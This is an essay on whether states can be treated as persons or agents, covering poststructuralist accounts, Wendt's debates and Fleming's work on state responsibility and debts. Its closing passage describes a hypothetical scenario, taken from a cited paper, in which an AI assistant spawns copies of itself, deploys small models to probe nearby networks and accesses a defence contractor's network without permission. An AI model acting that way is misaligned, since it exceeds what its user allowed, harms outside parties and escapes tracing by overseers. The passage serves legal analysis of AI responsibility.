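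Krolikowski's case is China, where nationalism gained ground after economic reform led to a crisis of belief in communism. A theorist of ontological security could say that China lost the story it told about itself and needed another. But the same events can also be explained in terms of individuals. Many Chinese people lost beliefs that had given their lives some order, and party leaders lost their main argument for ruling. In the 1990s the party introduced a patriotic education campaign that taught children how foreign powers had humiliated the country. Both accounts lead us to expect more nationalism, so its rise isn't evidence for an anxious state. The Friedman-style defence needs evidence that favours one account over the other.

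The events of May 1999 seem to favour the account about people. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, officials in Beijing provided buses to take students to protest at the American embassy, then ended the protests a few days later. Leaders who wanted popular support but feared crowds had reason to do both. A defender of state persons can correctly reply that individuals also express anger and then restrain themselves, but in this case one group of people was restraining another.

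Scholars have defended ontological security against this kind of worry for over a decade, and *State Consciousness and Ontological Security*, Duck of Minerva's reply to Lerner, calls on them to stop repeating those defences and move on. It argues that the concept has proved useful for studying struggles over identity at several levels at once. This doesn't answer Krolikowski, because a concept can be useful for studying citizens and parties and still be misleading about states.

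*States and ontological security* gives a better answer because it specifies which states the theory covers. It argues that only polities that claim to be people's main source of ontological security seek it themselves. On this view, a medieval king whose subjects relied on the Church for certainty would not have needed it, while a communist party that claimed to explain all of history might have. This makes the theory easier to test, though we could still describe the need as belonging to the party's leaders.

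In *From State's Agency to Essentialism*, Hu questions the assumption that a state is a unified person by examining how participants in Chinese debates on ethnic governance deal with national unity and internal diversity. A theory that assumes unity from the start will have trouble explaining the actions of officials, such as China's, who are still trying to bring it about.

### One decision or two hundred states

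A theory of how states interact may need to assume much less unity within each state than a study of one government's decision does. Fiammenghi uses this point to defend Waltz, whom Wendt had accused of quietly assuming that all states are cautious egoists. On Fiammenghi's reading, Waltz assumes only that states want all sorts of things and that not all of them are permanently peaceful. Each government then has to guard against the others, and may ally with a state whose ideology it detests, as Britain did with the Soviet Union in 1941. James Fearon made a similar point in 1998, adding that Waltz's states all place some value on survival.

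In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that households choosing at random among the things they could afford would still, on average, buy less of a good when its price rose, because they could no longer afford as much of it. The result does not require any household to have consistent preferences, let alone to be one agent.

Errors can also cancel out over many cases. Suppose ignoring factions makes an analyst's estimate of military spending wrong by about 2 percentage points for a typical state. If the errors are unrelated, her average for 100 states will be wrong by only about 0.2 percentage points. But if armies gain influence everywhere at once, as they might in a general crisis, the errors all go in the same direction and the average is as inaccurate as the individual estimates. Averaging also doesn't help with a single case, such as predicting in July 1990 whether Iraq would invade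 Kuwait.

Researchers who study government agencies face the same choice. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, grant that we can learn a lot about an agency's overall performance by treating it as a unified whole, but this hides its internal conflicts. They prefer to start from individuals because the mechanisms are then specific and researchers can verify them.

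Even theories about many states have trouble explaining how a state falls apart. Bueno de Mesquita's *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models* discusses a 1989 model, built on assumptions like Waltz's, which implies that a state never ceases to exist if it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one. But Austria-Hungary and the Soviet Union both disappeared. The model's other assumptions may be partly responsible for this failure, but a theory whose smallest unit is a whole state cannot describe how one breaks up.

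Bueno de Mesquita argues that rational choice theory neither requires nor forbids treating the state as one actor, and that models that include politics within states have the better empirical record under every kind of regime. He thinks the assumption of a unitary state survives because realists took their main ideas from European monarchies, where equating the ruler's wishes with the national interest was fairly reasonable. Elsewhere, leaders may gain from decisions that harm the country. One of his examples is John F. Kennedy, who he says may have risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba to avoid impeachment, despite knowing that the missiles hardly changed the military balance. Bueno de Mesquita helped develop the models he praises, so this is an advocate's summary, and Kennedy's motives in particular remain open to dispute.

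The model with three ministries will nearly always fit past decisions better than the unitary model, whether or not it is closer to the truth, because it has three preferred points and a set of weights to adjust, while the unitary model has only one point. A fair comparison tests both models on decisions that the analyst didn't look at when building either one.

Anyone deciding whether to treat a group as one agent, for a particular purpose and over a particular period, can therefore ask four things:

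1. Are its aims stable? The same aims should explain its choices for years, including after a change of ministers. If they shift, we should find out whether anyone changed their mind or whether a different faction gained influence.
2. Are its parts consistent with one another? What the diplomats promise, what the treasury pays for and what the army does in the same months should fit a single set of aims.
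3. Does it correct inconsistencies? When two parts contradict each other, somebody should notice, and there should be a procedure that makes one of them give way. The Japanese cabinet in 1931 noticed but could not make the army obey.
4. Does treating it as one agent predict new decisions better than a model of its parts does? If the two do equally well, the simpler one is more convenient, but convenience is no evidence that the group is an agent.

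## How do poststructuralists explain why states look like persons?

We have to know who belongs to a group before we can ask whether its parts act consistently. To say that Japan contradicted itself in 1931, for example, we have to count the officers in Manchuria as part of Japan and the Chinese around them as outsiders. Poststructuralists in international relations ask how people came to draw such lines, and why the group inside them then looks like a person with wants and fears.

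An individualist who hears that France is angry looks for the angry people. A poststructuralist also asks how those people came to be French citizens and officials, and why anyone treats their words as France's. Suppose a border guard turns a traveller away. For the individualist, the guard made the decision, and "France refused him entry" is shorthand for that. But she can refuse him only because many people treat a certain line as a border, and he is a foreigner only because of papers that other officials did or didn't issue. Her refusal also helps maintain the border. Replacing "France" with "the guard" therefore doesn't get to anything more basic, since the same practice makes her a guard, him a foreigner and France a country.

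Charlotte Epstein, who works in this tradition, argues in *Theorizing Agency in Hobbes's Wake* (2013) that both of the main models of agency in IR remain tied to the natural individual whom Hobbes described. These models are the rationalists' rational actor and the "self" of the constructivists, who think that states' interests depend on shared ideas. If she is right, constructivists and individualists both start from actors who already exist, and they disagree about whether states are among them.

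### Foreign policy and the making of an inside

David Campbell gave the best-known poststructuralist account of a state in *Writing Security* (1992), which is about how Americans have described their enemies. He argues that foreign policy comes before the state, whereas most scholars assume that the state comes first. As Laffey explains, Campbell uses "foreign policy" without capitals for all the ways people in a place describe what is alien and threatening. When people speaking for the state draw on these descriptions, he calls it "Foreign Policy" with capitals. By separating a domestic inside from a foreign outside, they define the nation they claim to be protecting.

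The start of the Cold War illustrates the idea. On 12 March 1947 President Harry Truman asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism, and nine days later he ordered loyalty investigations of federal employees. The usual explanation is that a foreign threat led to precautions at home. Campbell's approach focuses on how the two measures together presented communism to Americans as foreign. An American communist could then seem foreign in his own country. A committee of Congress was already investigating "un-American activities" by Americans, a phrase that makes sense only if being American means more than having American citizenship.

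Campbell says that something counts as a danger to the nation only when people interpret it as one, and that the harm it does doesn't settle the matter. He doesn't deny that Soviet weapons could kill people. One of his cases is the war on drugs. In the mid-1980s smoking killed nearly 400,000 Americans a year, and much of the tobacco came from North Carolina. Illegal drugs, including cocaine from Colombia, killed several thousand a year. Yet in 1986 Ronald Reagan declared the drug trade, rather than smoking, a threat to national security.

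Campbell argues that a state can never stop this work, because it has no identity apart from it. He writes that "stasis would be death" for a state that ended its practices of representation.

Campbell's 1993 book on the Gulf War, *Politics Without Principle*, applies the argument to the war that Lakoff had analysed as a fairy tale with a villain, a victim and a hero. Campbell is more interested in the idea of sovereignty. Once people described the events of August 1990 as one sovereign state crossing another's border, Iraq alone was responsible, and others could use force against it. Campbell points out that British officials had described the border in letters in the 1920s, but United Nations surveyors marked it on the ground only after the war. He also thinks that the United States was more involved in the crisis than this description suggested, since it had dropped its national energy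 policy and doubled its reliance on imported oil in a decade. By defending Kuwait's sovereignty, Americans and their allies also confirmed what kind of states they lived in.

Campbell compares this with Bosnia, where the United States at first stayed out. He thinks two norms were involved, sovereignty and the weaker belief that each nation should have its own territory. The second norm was not an issue over Kuwait, but it was in Bosnia, where American officials could not connect their country's identity with the defence of a multicultural society.

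Laffey, a historical materialist, objects that Campbell attributes the Gulf War to the norm of sovereignty alone and hardly discusses oil. Washington had often ignored that norm in the region, for example when the CIA backed the 1953 coup in Iran. The Security Council's response to an earlier war supports the objection. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the Council took six days to pass a resolution, which asked both sides to stop fighting but did not tell Iraq to withdraw. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council demanded its withdrawal the same day. Iraq violated the same norm both times, so something else must explain the different responses.

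Bosnia raises a similar difficulty. The United States recognised it as a sovereign state in April 1992, and in May the Security Council demanded an end to outside interference there. Officials were already using the language of sovereignty, but NATO didn't begin a sustained bombing campaign until three years later. Campbell could reply that people have to apply a norm, and that they apply it selectively. That is surely right, but it doesn't explain why they applied it so forcefully to Kuwait, which is hard to explain without the oil market and Washington's relations with Gulf governments.

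### Doing things in a state's name

Campbell takes his main idea, performativity, from the philosopher Judith Butler. J. L. Austin introduced the term "performative" for an utterance that does what it says, as when you promise by saying "I promise". Butler applied the idea to gender, arguing that repeated feminine acts produce the inner femininity they seem to express. People can't simply choose a gender, because others enforce the norms and much of the repetition is compulsory, but they have some freedom in how they repeat the norms. Butler compares this repetition to a judge citing the law, which makes her ruling binding and renews the law's authority.

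Cynthia Weber, also a poststructuralist, applied this idea to states in "Performative States" (1998). She argued that a sovereign state is always becoming a subject, and that its acts make it seem to have existed before them. Her earlier book, *Simulating Sovereignty* (1995), looks at how governments justify invading other countries, including Panama.

In May 1989 Guillermo Endara appeared to have won Panama's presidential election, but the military ruler, Manuel Noriega, annulled it. That December, as American troops were about to invade, Endara took the oath of office on an American military base. American officials could then say that they were acting for Panama against a usurper. The UN General Assembly voted 75 to 20 to deplore the invasion as a violation of Panama's sovereignty. Both sides assumed that Panama had a will of its own, and they argued about who expressed it. On Weber's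 approach, arguments like this help sustain the idea that a state has such a will.

The comparison with gender is weaker in one respect. A person who repeats feminine gestures has the same body each time, but the people who perform Panama are mostly different from one decade to the next, so it's less clear what makes all their performances belong to one state.

### The same state from one year to the next

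In *Second natures*, Bartelson (1998) asks whether the state is identical with itself. By common sense, a thing has an identity if it is undivided, distinct from other things, and continuous in space and time. Bartelson examines how four kinds of IR theory apply these criteria to states, and concludes that the search for the state's identity ends in either a circle or an infinite regress. He had earlier written a history of sovereignty inspired by Michel Foucault, and people often count him among the poststructuralists. But his criticism also applies to poststructuralism, which is one of the four kinds of theory he examines.

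The break-ups of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia show how such a circle can arise. Russia, which had about three quarters of the Soviet Union's territory and half its people, took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations at the end of 1991. In 1992 Serbia and Montenegro, which had about two fifths of Yugoslavia's territory, claimed to be the same state as the old Yugoslavia. The General Assembly told them to apply as a new member, and they joined in 2000.

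If we say that Russia continued the Soviet Union because other governments went on treating it as the same state, our explanation already uses the idea of "the same state" that it is meant to explain. If we say instead that the state's institutions continued, we have to explain what makes an institution the same from one year to the next, and whatever we cite will raise the question again.

Bartelson's puzzle does not show that states are unreal, because philosophers have similar trouble with human beings and with ships whose planks are replaced one by one. The Soviet and Yugoslav cases do support the view that practice settles a state's identity. The other former Soviet republics supported Russia's claim to the Soviet seat at the UN, while several former Yugoslav republics opposed Serbia's claim to Yugoslavia's seat. No one could have deduced these outcomes from facts about territory and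 population alone.

### Stories and speaking positions

Another answer is that a state remains the same state because people keep telling one story about it. Neumann attributes this idea to Wendt, who calls states purposive actors "with a sense of Self" and argues that the self is a narrative structure, drawing on scholars including the philosopher Paul Ricoeur and the political scientist Erik Ringmar. Ringmar's main case is Sweden, which entered the Thirty Years War in 1630, a year after a peace conference at Lübeck turned its envoys away. Ringmar thinks King Gustavus Adolphus went to war largely to make others accept the story he and his court told, in which Sweden was a great kingdom and deserved a hearing.

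Neumann warns against organicism, the picture of the state as a living body. The choice between this picture and that of a narrative self matters most for people who disagree with the majority. A Swede who opposes the war has a different version of Sweden's story, but he looks more like a disease if Sweden is an organism. A story also needs people to tell it, so someone who speaks of a narrative self is less likely to forget them. Neumann's studies of how Europeans have described outsiders owe much to poststructuralism, but one needn't be a poststructuralist to believe in a narrative self, as Wendt's use of the idea shows.

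Berenskoetter (2014), in *Parameters of a national biography*, likewise describes the nation-state as a bounded community held together by a biographical narrative. He contrasts this with the view, central to Campbell's account, that a nation comes into being by setting itself against others. A community might get its identity from what its members remember and hope for, without an enemy abroad. West Germany after 1949, for example, defined itself largely against the Nazi state before it. A follower of Campbell might answer that the Nazi past was another outsider, but that makes "foreign" so broad that almost any national story would fit Campbell's account.

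In an earlier article, *Who speaks?*, Epstein (2011) proposes to do without the concept of the self, which she says IR scholars borrowed uncritically from psychology. She turns to the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, for whom a person becomes a subject by entering a language that other people made. A child who learns to say "I", for example, uses the same word for herself as everyone else does. Scholars who follow Epstein can study the positions from which people say "we" without deciding whether a state has anything like a personality.

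Whaling, the subject of Epstein's 2008 book, is a good example. An Australian company hunted sperm whales until November 1978, but in 1979 the Australian government adopted a policy of opposing whaling worldwide. On an approach like Epstein's, governments could take one of two positions in the debate, whaling state or anti-whaling state, and Australian delegates moved from one to the other. A theorist who believes nations have selves would have to say instead that Australia's personality had changed within months.

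Epstein claims that studying discourse is simpler than studying selves and stays closer to the evidence. She seems to be right, since delegates' speeches are on record and a researcher can check who said what. But to explain why Australia's position changed, the researcher also has to look at the public campaign against the last whaling station, the station's falling profits and the official inquiry that recommended a ban.

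### Jackson's persons and the animals in court

Patrick Jackson's contribution to the 2004 forum applies the argument to human beings as well as states. Jackson, who isn't strictly a poststructuralist, starts from social relations, which he says make persons through a process he calls "personation". On this view, we should look for the practices through which people come to treat something as an actor with certain properties, rather than for an essence that makes it a person.

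A newborn child illustrates his point. Her parents name her, a registrar enters her in a book, and relatives talk to her and supply her answers long before she can understand them. Similarly, people give a new state a name, a flag and a seat in an assembly, and a delegate answers when the chair calls on the country to vote.

Wendt agrees that persons depend on processes that maintain a boundary with the outside world, but he rejects the stronger claim, which he attributes to Jackson, that persons are social "all the way down". He objects by pointing to animal trials. In 1457, a court at Savigny in Burgundy sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy. If social practice were enough to make a person in every sense, the sow would have been one, but she didn't understand the charge or the judge's role. Wendt concludes that psychological persons organise themselves from within, in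 a way their social setting can't fully explain.

The reply works against anyone who thinks that recognition can give something a mind, but Jackson may not need to claim this. By Wendt's own distinctions, the sow was a legal person, and legal personhood requires only social recognition.

States also differ from pigs in a way that supports Jackson's view. The trial didn't change how the sow's mind worked, but people respond to how others classify them. When other governments recognise a new state, its politicians have to set up a foreign ministry, instruct an ambassador and agree on a single position before each vote at the United Nations. Recognition can therefore help to create the internal organisation that Wendt looks for, though it doesn't always do so. Somalia, for example, was recognised for years while it had no effective government. So Wendt is right that recognition doesn't guarantee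 this organisation, but Jackson could still be right that much of it comes from how others treat the state. Even if both are right, we still don't know whether a state's internal organisation amounts to a mind.

### Reification as something people keep doing

Poststructuralists think reification is a continuing practice that the state needs in order to exist. Whitehead thought of misplaced concreteness as an error that a careful thinker can correct, so by his standard a scholar need only remember that "France" stands for many people. Poststructuralists think this underestimates the problem, because clerks, soldiers and taxpayers will go on treating France as a thing however carefully the scholar writes.

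Jacob Schiff, who is better described as a critical theorist than as a poststructuralist, used a similar idea in a 2008 article against Wendt. He objects that calling the state "real" conceals the activity that makes it seem real. For example, someone who is told that Panama is a real person has no reason to ask who arranged the oath on the American base.

The activity is easiest to notice when it goes slightly wrong. In his Duck of Minerva post, Pratt says he enjoys the photographs of leaders at G20 summits wearing the host country's traditional clothes because the leaders look awkward. A viewer can see from their discomfort in unfamiliar clothes that it takes them some effort to stand for countries.

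Schiff's point doesn't refute Wendt, because something can depend on continuous human activity and still be real. A bank fails if enough depositors stop believing in it, but until then it really does lend money. Schiff's point does show that an inquiry into states shouldn't end with calling them real, because that leaves open who keeps them going and what would happen if those people stopped.

Hay (2014), in *Neither real nor fictitious but 'as if real'*, looks for a position between treating the state as real and treating it as a fiction. Many IR scholars accept that states are *as if persons*, but Hay's claim is about whether the state exists at all. He groups it with capitalism, patriarchy and class, as an abstraction that nobody can observe directly and that scholars have to judge by what it helps them analyse. In his account the state has no agency, but it defines settings in which certain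 people may act in its name. Hay agrees with the poststructuralists only up to a point, because they would also ask how those people became actors.

Calling the state "as if real" is not obviously an improvement on calling it "real". When a tax inspector freezes a bank account, the bank obeys because its managers expect courts and police to back her, and those expectations are as real as anything in social life. Hay's other suggestion is more useful. He holds that the state's unity is at best partial, and that it changes as some tendencies unify its institutions and others divide them. A researcher can then ask how united a particular government was in a particular year.

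### Who did it, and could we find out?

If practices produce both states and officials, it is hard to say who is responsible for starting anything. Roxanne Lynn Doty, a poststructuralist, accepts this difficulty. IR scholars had long debated whether people's actions produce social structures or structures produce the actions. In *Aporia*, Doty (1997) argues that every proposed solution ends up favoring one side. Either structures determine what people do, or the theorist assumes individuals who were fully formed beforehand. She wants scholars to start from practice and treat which comes first as undecidable. She adds that these practices always involve power, because fixing one meaning for "border" or "citizen" excludes others.

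Wight (1999) replies in *They Shoot Dead Horses Don't They?* that Doty treats solving the problem as all or nothing. He argues that the theorists she criticises had offered alternatives to individualism and to its opposite, and that these should be judged by whether they are better or worse than what came before. He also thinks that describing only the positions people occupy leaves too much out. His own account of agency has three layers: a person's own capacities, including intentions and a point of view; the position she occupies, such as a diplomat's; and the way the two combine, which differs from person to person. Wight insists that this account must not turn the state into a human being.

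The case of Chiune Sugihara shows why the layers are useful. In the summer of 1940, as Japan's vice-consul in Kaunas, Lithuania, he issued more than 2,000 transit visas, most of them to Jewish refugees, although many applicants lacked the papers that his instructions required. His position explains why the visas could get people across a border, but not why he issued them when most consuls with similar instructions followed those instructions. An accurate answer to whether Japan rescued these people has to mention both the authority of his office and his decision to stretch it. A poststructuralist can add how states had made people into refugees who needed visas, but Sugihara's decision remains part of the explanation.

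Campbell has particular trouble with such decisions. According to Laffey, he denies that officials stand behind Foreign Policy as its authors. He also rejects Richard Ashley's earlier suggestion that it serves as a cover for the interests of ruling coalitions. Yet he says the texts he studied come from people with greater access to social resources, whom he equates with state officials. It is consistent to say that officials write the texts and that their offices depend on earlier texts. But a writer who leaves out the officials is soon saying that discourse constructs the state or that representation requires an enemy. This treats discourse as a thing that acts by itself, which is the mistake that critics of personification began by condemning.

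Campbell's account is also hard to test. If a state always needs dangers to define itself, Americans should have looked for new ones when the Cold War ended. Some did, and Campbell points to drugs and to alarm about Japanese economic power. But American military spending also fell, from about 6 per cent of national income in 1986 to about 3 per cent in 1999. Campbell allows that when an external threat is missing, struggles at home over the meaning of "America" can define the state instead. With that addition, it is hard to imagine any events that would count against his account. Laffey adds that Campbell calls identities unstable and says they might fail to reproduce themselves, yet the American identity in his history lasts for centuries, and he doesn't explain in detail why. Laffey suggests looking at what the repeated talk of danger left behind, such as the Department of Defense, whose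 existence makes more such talk likely.

The account would be easier to test if it made a prediction that its rivals don't. For example, researchers could look at periods when citizens disputed who belonged to the nation but no foreign government had done anything new. If Campbell is right, officials should talk more about foreign danger in those periods. An individualist might expect the same, reasoning that leaders invent threats to distract voters. The researchers should therefore compare public speeches with secret documents, since cynical leaders would speak differently in private.

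One such document is NSC-68, the top-secret report of April 1950 that called for a large American military build-up and was not made public until 1975. Drafted by a group led by Paul Nitze, it described a struggle between freedom and slavery in terms as stark as those of any campaign speech. That seems to favour Campbell, since there were no voters to impress. But Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later wrote that the report's purpose had been to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'", so at least one of the people in charge meant its language to sway other officials. It could do so because those officials already thought of the United States as the defender of freedom.

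## Does personifying states excuse harm, or is it needed to hold them responsible?

Acheson wanted to persuade officials who controlled money and soldiers, and he asked for both in the name of the United States. People who speak for a state can demand a great deal from those who live in it. They can also incur debts and harm people, and the debts and claims for compensation can remain long after they leave office. Moral critics of personification worry mainly about the demands, while its defenders reply that someone has to be responsible for the debts and for compensating the victims.

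### What a state could demand of its own people

A human being has a right to live and may fight an attacker to protect it. She may also defend her honour. If a state is a person in the same sense, it seems to have these rights too, but other people have to do the fighting. President Richard Nixon promised Americans "peace with honor" in Vietnam, and more than 20,000 American soldiers died there between his inauguration in 1969 and the peace agreement of 1973. Unlike a man who fights a duel over his honour, Nixon was risking the lives of conscripts rather than his own. He also argued that a hasty withdrawal would destroy other countries' confidence in the United States. An opponent could examine that argument by asking which countries would lose confidence and what they would do, but a claim about how much honour the United States had left is much harder to examine.

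The idea that states have a right to survive raises a similar doubt. Czech and Slovak politicians dissolved Czechoslovakia at the end of 1992 without holding a referendum, although polls suggested that most citizens wanted to keep it. Those citizens had a grievance, but hardly anyone thinks the politicians also wronged Czechoslovakia itself, as they would have wronged a human being by killing him.

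Wendt admits that his view removes one protection against claims made on a state's behalf. If a state is nothing but its members, it seems to follow that individuals are the ultimate holders of rights, as liberals believe. Wendt calls this a "metaphysical firewall" against the claims he associates with fascism, genocide and war. He does not want to overturn liberalism, but he thinks that if states are real persons, liberals will have to defend it another way.

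Denying that states are persons has never protected individuals very well. A dictator can believe that only individuals exist and still sacrifice some of them to enrich the rest. And not all the horrors on Wendt's list depend on the idea that the state is a person. Mussolini wrote that the state was absolute and individuals only relative to it, but Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* that the state was a means of preserving a race.

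Losing the firewall may also matter less than Wendt fears. By his own three tests, states have intentions but, if physicalism is true, no experiences. Intentions alone don't seem to create a claim on others, since a shark's aim of eating a swimmer gives it no right to do so. People who think a being has claims on us for its own sake usually think so because it can suffer or enjoy its life, which a state without experiences cannot do. So a conscript could accept Wendt's account of the state's purposes and still question whether he should die for them.

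### People their state does not speak for

Lomas pointed to people whom "their" state does not represent: the forest-dweller, the nomad and the secessionist. Some groups in the Brazilian Amazon avoid all contact with outsiders, so a minister who says that Brazil wants a new dam can't be reporting anything they told him. A Tuareg herder who moves his animals between Mali and Niger lives under two governments and may feel that neither is his. A secessionist knows which state claims him but wants to leave it.

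One of the theories Wendt draws on seems to leave room for dissent. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a group can have an intention its members don't share, as long as they are "jointly committed" to it. This means that each member accepts an obligation to act on it, can be held to account by the others, and may not withdraw alone. This fits a minister who has lost a vote in cabinet. But the forest-dweller has never accepted any obligation, and a secessionist whose grandparents lost a war to the state may say the same.

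Wendt distinguishes states from Gilbert's groups because a state has a central authority that can impose binding decisions on its members. That authority explains how the government can build the dam, but not why the people whose forest it floods ought to accept it. Their case shows that we can't infer what everyone inside a state's borders wants or owes from what the state has decided. It is still compatible with Wendt's claim that Brazil has intentions, since a group can intend something that some people on its territory reject.

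### Blaming too many people, and too few

Punishing a state differs from punishing a person because a state's citizens can object that they had no say in what it did. After the Gulf War, the Security Council made Iraq pay compensation for the invasion of Kuwait out of its oil revenue. Iraq paid about 52 billion dollars and finished in January 2022, 15 years after Saddam's execution. By then, most living Iraqis had been born after the invasion.

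In *Leviathan on a Leash*, Fleming (2020) uses Hobbes to defend holding states responsible, but he doesn't play down its effects on people. In *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash (1)*, written for an online colloquium on the book, he asks why Iraqis should have had to pay for the war of a dictator who terrorised them. He says that making them pay looks like "a ghastly form of guilt-by-association" by the standards we apply between individuals.

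Punishing a state is more dangerous than making it pay compensation, because the size of the damage limits, at least in principle, what victims can claim. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Fleming argues that no impartial authority can decide whether a "criminal state" has been punished enough, so other states would decide for themselves and punish it too harshly. They could also present a war as a punishment. He concedes that victors have also abused reparations, such as those they imposed on Germany after the First World War.

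Describing states as persons can also protect guilty individuals. At the Nuremberg trial of 1945–46, defence lawyers argued that international law dealt with the acts of sovereign states and provided no punishment for individuals. The judges answered that crimes against international law are committed by men, not abstract entities. People can use "Germany invaded Poland" to blame a child in Hamburg or to excuse a field marshal, but neither conclusion follows from the sentence. The Allies hanged ministers and generals, and also took reparations from Germany.

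### A loan that outlives the government

Suppose a government borrows 10 billion dollars for 30 years, at 5 per cent interest, to build a port. It must pay 500 million a year in interest and repay the 10 billion at the end, a total of 25 billion. When it loses an election after four years, it has paid 2 billion, and the other 23 billion, or 92 per cent, remains to be paid.

If the state doesn't owe that money, it is hard to say who does. The finance minister who signed the contract can't repay it herself, and the lender never expected her to. If her government was the debtor, the debt ended with the election. If the debtors were the people who were citizens when she signed, some of them die every year, and a girl born a year after the election owes nothing, although she will be 25 and may be using the port when the 10 billion falls due. Lenders would foresee this and refuse to lend for longer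 than a government was likely to last.

Fleming makes the same argument about treaties, which would lapse with every change of government if they bound only the government that signed them. An individualist could answer that the obligation belongs to an office, and that each new finance minister inherits it. That answer works for an election but less well for a revolution, which may abolish the office. In 1918 the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsar's debts, including bonds that many French families had bought. In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia agreed to pay France 400 million dollars to settle old claims, including those of the bondholders. The French had continued to treat Russia as the debtor through two changes of regime.

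This is a good argument for a lasting debtor, but it gives us no reason to think the debtor has a mind, since the lender only needs to know whom to bill and whether they will pay.

### Owning an action without performing it

Fleming's account of sentences about states allows for a debtor of this kind. In *Artificial persons and attributed actions*, he takes "North Korea conducted a nuclear test" to name the owner of the action, meaning whoever is responsible for it, and to leave open who performed it. Someone who says "I bought a house" may likewise have been on holiday while an agent signed the papers. Fleming rejects both the usual literal reading, that a single agent called North Korea carried out the test, and the usual metaphorical reading, that the sentence is shorthand for one about individuals.

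Unlike the house-buyer, a state can't appoint its own agent, so someone else has to appoint one for it. Hobbes noted that even a Roman god, which he considered a figment of the brain, could own property through people with authority to act for it. Fleming compares the state to a character in a play and its officials to the actors. Subjects authorise the officials, the officials act in the state's name, and the subjects receive the resulting benefits and burdens.

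A theory of state responsibility then has to settle whether an official's act was an act of state, whether the state that owes is still the state that acted, and which people should bear the burden. These questions are fairly easy to answer for the port loan, because the minister had authority to borrow and an unbroken series of authorised governments connects her to her successors, who collect the money in taxes. Revolutions are harder, because revolutionaries often deny that they are successors to the previous government.

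In 1923, William Howard Taft, the chief justice of the United States, arbitrated a dispute over whether a loan was an act of the Costa Rican state. Federico Tinoco had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fled two years later, shortly after the Royal Bank of Canada lent his government money. The next government refused to repay it. Taft decided that Tinoco's government had been real and that its acts could bind Costa Rica, even though Britain had never recognised it. But he rejected the bank's claim because the bank had known that Tinoco and his brother wanted the money for their own use abroad. Taft could decide all this without asking what Costa Rica believed or wanted.

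Fleming's theory seems to support both halves of that decision. In *Reply to Critics by Sean Fleming (5)*, he says that a government counts as authorised if a substantial number of its subjects accept it as legitimate, however badly it behaves. If only decent governments counted, states would never be responsible for atrocities. Jerónimo Rilla, one of the critics, had raised the case of Argentina. The democratic government that followed its last military regime could have disowned the regime's crimes, but acknowledged them as "state terrorism". Rilla thinks this makes more sense if the state is an agent that can be culpable. Fleming replies that enough Argentines probably accepted the regime for its crimes to be Argentina's anyway. That answers Rilla's example, but "a substantial number" is vague, and creditors and victims will want to know how many subjects must accept a government for it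 to count as authorised.

### Where attribution runs out

Fleming accepts that a state without a mind can't be guilty. Suppose you authorise an estate agent to buy you a house and don't care about its colour. She likes red, so she buys a red one. You have bought a red house without intending to buy a red one. If she knowingly passes a forged deed to the person buying your old house, and you don't know it's forged, you have passed a forged deed, but only she is culpable. Fleming concludes that an agent's actions can count as her client's, while her intentions can't. So if a soldier murders a civilian, the killing counts as the state's action and the state owes compensation, but the guilt is the soldier's.

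The law doesn't always separate acts from intentions. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1909 that a company can be criminally guilty because of an employee's intent. Genocide is a harder case, because killing counts as genocide only if the killers intend to destroy a group. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a state can be responsible for committing genocide, although it found that Serbia had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, not committed it. Fleming could say that the killers' intent makes the act genocide, and that the state owns the act without having intended anything itself. This is consistent, but it means a state could own a genocide and be guilty of nothing, which survivors may find hard to accept.

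Attribution also has trouble when no individual is to blame. Five clerks in a ministry might each receive one report about a crack in a dam and reasonably judge it to be minor. If the dam then bursts, Fleming can explain why the state owes the victims money, but he can't say that the ministry was negligent, as distinct from its staff. The obvious complaint is that nobody there put the five reports together. Applying that complaint to the ministry itself requires something like List and Pettit's group agent, which is supposed to check its beliefs against one another. Wendt cites the sociologist Hans Geser, who argued that organisations can be more moral than individuals because it is harder for them to plead ignorance or human frailty, and by that standard the ministry has less of an excuse than its clerks.

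Finally, even if Greece owes a debt, we still need a reason why a 20-year-old Greek should pay it. Lechner, in *Lechner on Leviathan on a Leash (2)*, asks whether we have to repay what a former government borrowed with the authority of an earlier generation, and complains that Fleming spends more effort on how states persist than on questions of right and obligation. Fleming answers that much of his book is about authorisation, which gives a government the right to act in the state's name. But the young Greek authorised nobody when the money was borrowed, and Fleming grants that many who bear such burdens have done nothing to deserve them. He defends imposing these burdens as politically legitimate, but not as just. He has also suggested reviving an idea from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, that every treaty should have an expiry date, which would at least limit how long a past generation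 can bind later ones.

### Does the factual question come first?

Wendt thinks we should find out what states are before we decide what they may claim or owe. He thinks liberals should want their doctrine to be "ontologically sound", even if that means facing uncomfortable truths. Lomas denies that the factual question comes before the moral one.

On debts and reparations, Lomas has the stronger argument. Taft and the French bondholders didn't need a theory of group minds. Wendt's own distinctions support this, since he says that social recognition alone makes something a legal or moral person. If so, governments can agree to treat a state as a debtor without discovering anything about its inner workings, and the reasons for agreeing are moral and practical.

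Wendt's argument is stronger when someone claims rights for a state for its own sake. He points out that an important reason to recognise women as persons was a fact about them, their capacity for rational action. Similarly, proof that states could suffer would make the conscript's question harder to answer. But we also need a moral view to establish that suffering is the relevant fact, rather than having intentions or lasting for centuries. Lomas can object to the harm that people do in the name of state persons, but that harm is no evidence that states lack intentions. A government that wants to send the conscript to war must still justify it to him by saying who will be better off.

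## Is an AI system one agent?

Costa Rica was easy to identify as a state when the Royal Bank of Canada wanted its money back, but someone harmed by an AI system may not know what to count as the system. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets his AI assistant, Claude, speed up his internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out a group of small, cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents visit him because his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody can trace the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

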